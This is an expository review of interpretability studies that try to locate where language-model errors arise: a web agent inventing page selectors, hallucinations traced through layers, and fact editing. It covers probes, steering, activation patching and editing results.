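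One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. The model tried to type into a search box that the list did not contain, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link. This was the most common pattern. The invented elements had names like "Search", "Find" or "Explore", which fitted the model's plan but not the page. Under the logit lens, such words ranked first in the last seven of the model's 28 layers. At layer 24 the top word was often the Chinese for "search", so the model apparently represented the idea before the English word.

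These errors look like a conflict between prompt and memory, since most large websites have a search box. But the definition of an error also covers any selector the model copied with a wrong character, and some selectors on these pages, such as "interface jsx-326752785 small", are about as hard to copy as a random identifier. If the 32.6% includes miscopied selectors as well as invented search boxes, the errors have more than one origin.

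### Predicting the error before the model writes it

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish invented actions from valid ones. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80 on new episodes. Probes did better at the start of the selector, after the model had written its thought and the type of action. The team concludes that the model is committed to the error before it starts to write. This would contradict a common assumption of these methods, that an error arises when it appears in the text.

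A probe could predict well without detecting a commitment, though, by learning to recognise harder pages, such as those with no search box. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, checked for this in a simpler agent that had to choose between acting and asking a question. For one model, a classifier that used only the prompt text predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99, so they do not treat their own near-perfect probes as evidence of a cause.

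Steering is a better test. Aghzal and colleagues turned the probe's weights $w$ into a direction that points towards valid actions,

$$\hat v = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\|w/\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ holds the spread of each entry of the internal vector, and added a multiple of it to the residual stream. The table gives the results at a strength of 40:

| Where the team added the direction | Layer | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken |
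|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector | 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the selector's text | 18 | 46.3% | 19.4% |
| Start of the selector, list in another format | 17 | 58.1% | 7.0% |

If the best result held for all actions, about 95 in every 1,000 would be errors instead of 326. But an error counted as fixed if the new action was on the list, even if that action was useless for the task. Doubling the strength fixed no errors and broke 97% of valid actions.

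Although the choice was predictable early, the first three rows also suggest that it could still be changed later. A push worked best at the start of the selector, which should have been too late if the model had been fully committed at the end of the prompt.

For the last row, the team replaced the original JSON list with a numbered list of the same selectors. The share of errors that the same direction fixed fell by 27 percentage points, which corresponds to 35 of 41 errors in the original format and 18 of 31 in the new one. With so few errors, the size of the drop is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The direction probably encodes something about the list's format as well as whether the action is valid.

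### No small set of components

Researchers who trace an error usually also assume that a few components produce most of it. To test this, Aghzal and colleagues started with valid actions and disturbed one component at a time, either multiplying a feed-forward layer's output by ten or adding noise to an attention head. Most changes had little effect, and the rest caused errors unlike those the agent makes on its own. With layer 15 amplified, for example, the model wrote "VA R-1000000000" and more zeros, which does not resemble a plan to search the site.

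The team then adapted the intervention from *ReDeEP*, which strengthens attention heads and weakens feed-forward layers. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of errors and broke 2.4% of valid actions. Intervening on ten heads that the team had selected for their individual effects fixed only 4 to 5% of errors.

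Activation patching gave a similar picture. The team took cases in which the model had begun the selector with "Search", added noise to one part of the prompt, and restored the original vectors one at a time to see how much of the word's probability came back:

| Noise added to | Probability of "Search" | Best recovery: whole residual stream | Best recovery: attention | Best recovery: feed-forward |
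|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the selector | 0.682 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Task description | 0.672 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Action list | 0.325 | 0.360 | 0.075 | 0.067 |

The action list clearly matters, but the recovery of 0.360 is little help in finding where in the model it matters. That figure came from restoring the whole residual stream in the last layer, which repairs any answer. The best attention layer and the best feed-forward layer each recovered only about a fifth as much.

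The test also does not show which part of the list led to "Search", and there may be no such part. "Search" is wrong because the list has no entry for it, and patching cannot restore the vector of a missing entry. The list was also not always the model's only source. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same selector earlier, so it could copy the selector from its record of past actions when noise made the list unreadable.

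### Runs that are hard to pair

Patching from a correct run into a faulty one requires two prompts that differ in one controlled way, but valid and invented actions usually come from different websites, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make pairs by deleting the model's correct action and running the same step again. The model invented an action in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared only about half their words. The team concludes that the assumption of a fixed baseline fails for agents.

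This argument is convincing for whole episodes but weaker for a single step. In the 38% of cases where the deletion worked, the two prompts had the same task, page and history and differed by one entry in the list, so they could be used as pairs for patching. A researcher could replace the entry with another of the same length, so that all later tokens kept their positions, and patch between the runs before they diverged. The study did not try this.

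### Two papers that name a place or a moment

In *From Noise to Narrative* (NeurIPS 2025), Suresh, Joseph and colleagues trace hallucinations to the middle layers of transformers. They shuffled the words in ordinary texts and used sparse autoencoders to count the active features in Pythia-160m, a very small language model. When they shuffled single words, layer 9 of 12 had 81 more active features than with the original text. Shuffling blocks of 30 words had a much smaller effect. They infer that a model imposes familiar concepts on input that lacks structure. However, they had trained the autoencoders on normal text, and an autoencoder may need more features to rebuild an unfamiliar vector even if the model does not use those features.

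They then had Gemma 2B-IT summarise 1,006 articles while another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). The features active while Gemma read the article predicted the score best at layer 11, where they explained 27% of the variation. They also predicted with 73% accuracy whether a score was above the median. Features from the last layer predicted nothing. This is weak evidence of an origin in layer 11, because the team had autoencoders for only five of the model's 18 layers. The features also describe the article, so they may reflect how hard it is to summarise, much as a probe may detect that a web page is difficult.

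The causal test is more informative. Suresh and colleagues switched off the ten most predictive features at layer 11 in the 252 worst cases, and the average hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72, so most of the hallucination remained. Two other things could also explain the drop. The worst cases in any sample tend to improve on a second attempt if the process is at all random, and the method also replaced the model's vectors with the autoencoder's imperfect copies. A comparison with ten random features would have helped to rule out both explanations, but the main text doesn't give one.

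Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, name a moment, the "commitment layer" at which an error becomes irreversible. They combine several tracing methods into a network of associations for each layer and score it by

$$\mathrm{DSS} = \frac{\text{strength of the correct associations}}{\text{strength of all active associations}} .$$

The score is 0.75 if the correct associations have a strength of 6 and the false ones 2, and 0.25 if the strengths are reversed. In one example from a Qwen 3 model, a false association with money began to compete with the correct one, a river, at layer 15. By layer 28 the false association had overtaken the correct one and stopped changing, so the researchers call this the commitment layer.

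In Bhatia and colleagues' tests, the score correlated at −0.863 with the hallucination rate. They calculate it from the last layer using the correct answer, so a low score may largely restate that the model is about to give a wrong answer. Every answer, true or false, must stop changing at some layer, so this alone does not show that layer 28 is a point of no return. Showing that would require steering the model before and after layer 28 and finding that only the earlier change worked. They suggest steering as a remedy but report no such test. They also acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the competing pathways and that each trace explains only one prompt.

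In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found that probes combining information across the layers of Llama-2-7B detected false answers better than simpler probes. They interpret this as evidence that the signal is spread across layers rather than confined to one. The better probes were also more powerful classifiers, which could account for part of the gain.

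### Locating a fact and editing it

If researchers can locate an error or a fact, it seems natural to make the repair there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact with the noise-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues, then used ROME, which rewrites part of one feed-forward layer, to make the model state something false, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

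Edits worked no better in layers where the tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. This is partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the location of a fact to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing a fact, where tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

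Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows which vectors carry a fact during a run, but their locations need not match the places where an edit can change the output.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) strengthens this warning. Earlier researchers had made a model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes. Steering 16 random heads the same way often had no noticeable effect, so the chosen heads looked special. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. They then tested 24 heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads matched retraining the whole model for truthfulness, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

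This means the web agent's error may not be located at layer 17, even though steering there succeeded. Heads and feed-forward layers may still matter despite the 8.9% from scaling them, because scaling is a crude edit and a trained one might have done far better.

Later work has not settled the question. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, report that edits restricted to the components that look up facts hold better across question formats, are harder to undo by retraining and have fewer side effects. These are stricter standards than whether an edit works at all. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tried to predict whether steering would change an answer without damaging related knowledge. Measures of where the information was located helped little. A trial with very weak steering predicted the effect of stronger steering far better.

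### The model or the tools

Models of this kind can have sharply localised mechanisms on other tasks. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) examines how a misleading cue affects answers to controlled physics prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, which belongs to the same model family as the web agent. Knocking out one attention head in layer 16 had an effect of 1.85 on the paper's scale. Knocking out the head with the same number had an effect of 0.54 in layer 15 and almost none in layer 17. The architecture alone therefore does not explain why the web agent's error is hard to localise.

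Zavattari and colleagues' agent falls between these cases. It received a request such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam" and three items, and had to either act or ask which item the user meant. Every prompt had a counterpart with the same request but different items, which made pairing easy. In five model families, moving the internal vector along one direction at a single layer turned 72 to 100% of unnecessary questions into actions. Random directions almost never did, but the team tested them only with a milder version of the change. In four of the families, that version worked in just 12 to 20% of cases even along the original direction.

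Zavattari and colleagues describe the decision as causally localised, yet their result closely resembles the 85.4% that Aghzal and colleagues count as a partial explanation. Both teams found a direction that controls the outcome at a depth roughly 55 to 80% of the way through the network. Neither team identified the heads or feed-forward layers that put the wrong value there. Zavattari and colleagues also restricted training to the layers they had located. This consistently worked in one family, Qwen2.5-3B, but in two others the model stopped asking questions even when it should have asked them.

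Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a reason why a direction can work in one prompt and fail in another. For a small push $v$ at internal vector $h$, the change in the probability of a concept's tokens is approximately

$$\sigma_p(J_h v)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c,\,J_h v).$$

Here $J_h v$ is the change in the logits, $r_c$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others, and $p$ weights each token by its current probability. The three factors measure how much the push affects the output, how open the context is to the concept, and whether the push favours the concept's tokens. If those tokens have a total probability of 0.5, the middle factor is 0.5. If their total probability is 0.0001, the middle factor is 0.01, and the same push has a fiftieth of the effect.

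In tests on four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, all three factors depended on the context. A poorly aligned direction could suppress the concept it stood for. A new list format changes both $h$ and the probabilities of the next tokens, so the web agent's steering direction could have less effect even if the model makes its decision the same way. Shafran and Geva also improved steering by 17 to 118% by restricting probes to directions that affect the output, so some of the failures in the web study may come from how the team chose its direction.

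The limits of the tools are even clearer with the sparse autoencoder. Aghzal and colleagues used one trained on ordinary text, and the ten features that best separated invented actions from valid ones mostly favoured unrelated words. An autoencoder trained on agents' actions might find more.

Some agent errors do not begin in the network. Zavattari and colleagues first studied a different fault, in which three models asked a question, received the answer and asked it again in 45 to 67% of episodes. The program had left the model's own question out of the next prompt, and once the team included it, the fault disappeared in both models they retested. The same omission cannot explain the web agent's errors, because that agent did see its last three steps. But a program could prevent all of those errors by having the model write the number of a list entry and then filling in the selector for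 it. The model might still choose a button that does not help, because this only restricts what it can write.

The evidence so far suggests that limited tools are the main reason nobody has traced the error further, since the study did not try single-step pairs or trained edits. The model does have redundancy, however, because it can take a selector from either the list or its history, and an invented search box depends on the absence of an entry. Patching between prompts that differ in one list entry would help show whether the tools or the model better explain the difficulty. If patching a few heads repaired most of the errors, the mechanism would be more local than it now appears. If the repair still took small contributions from many layers, the model itself would be the better explanation.
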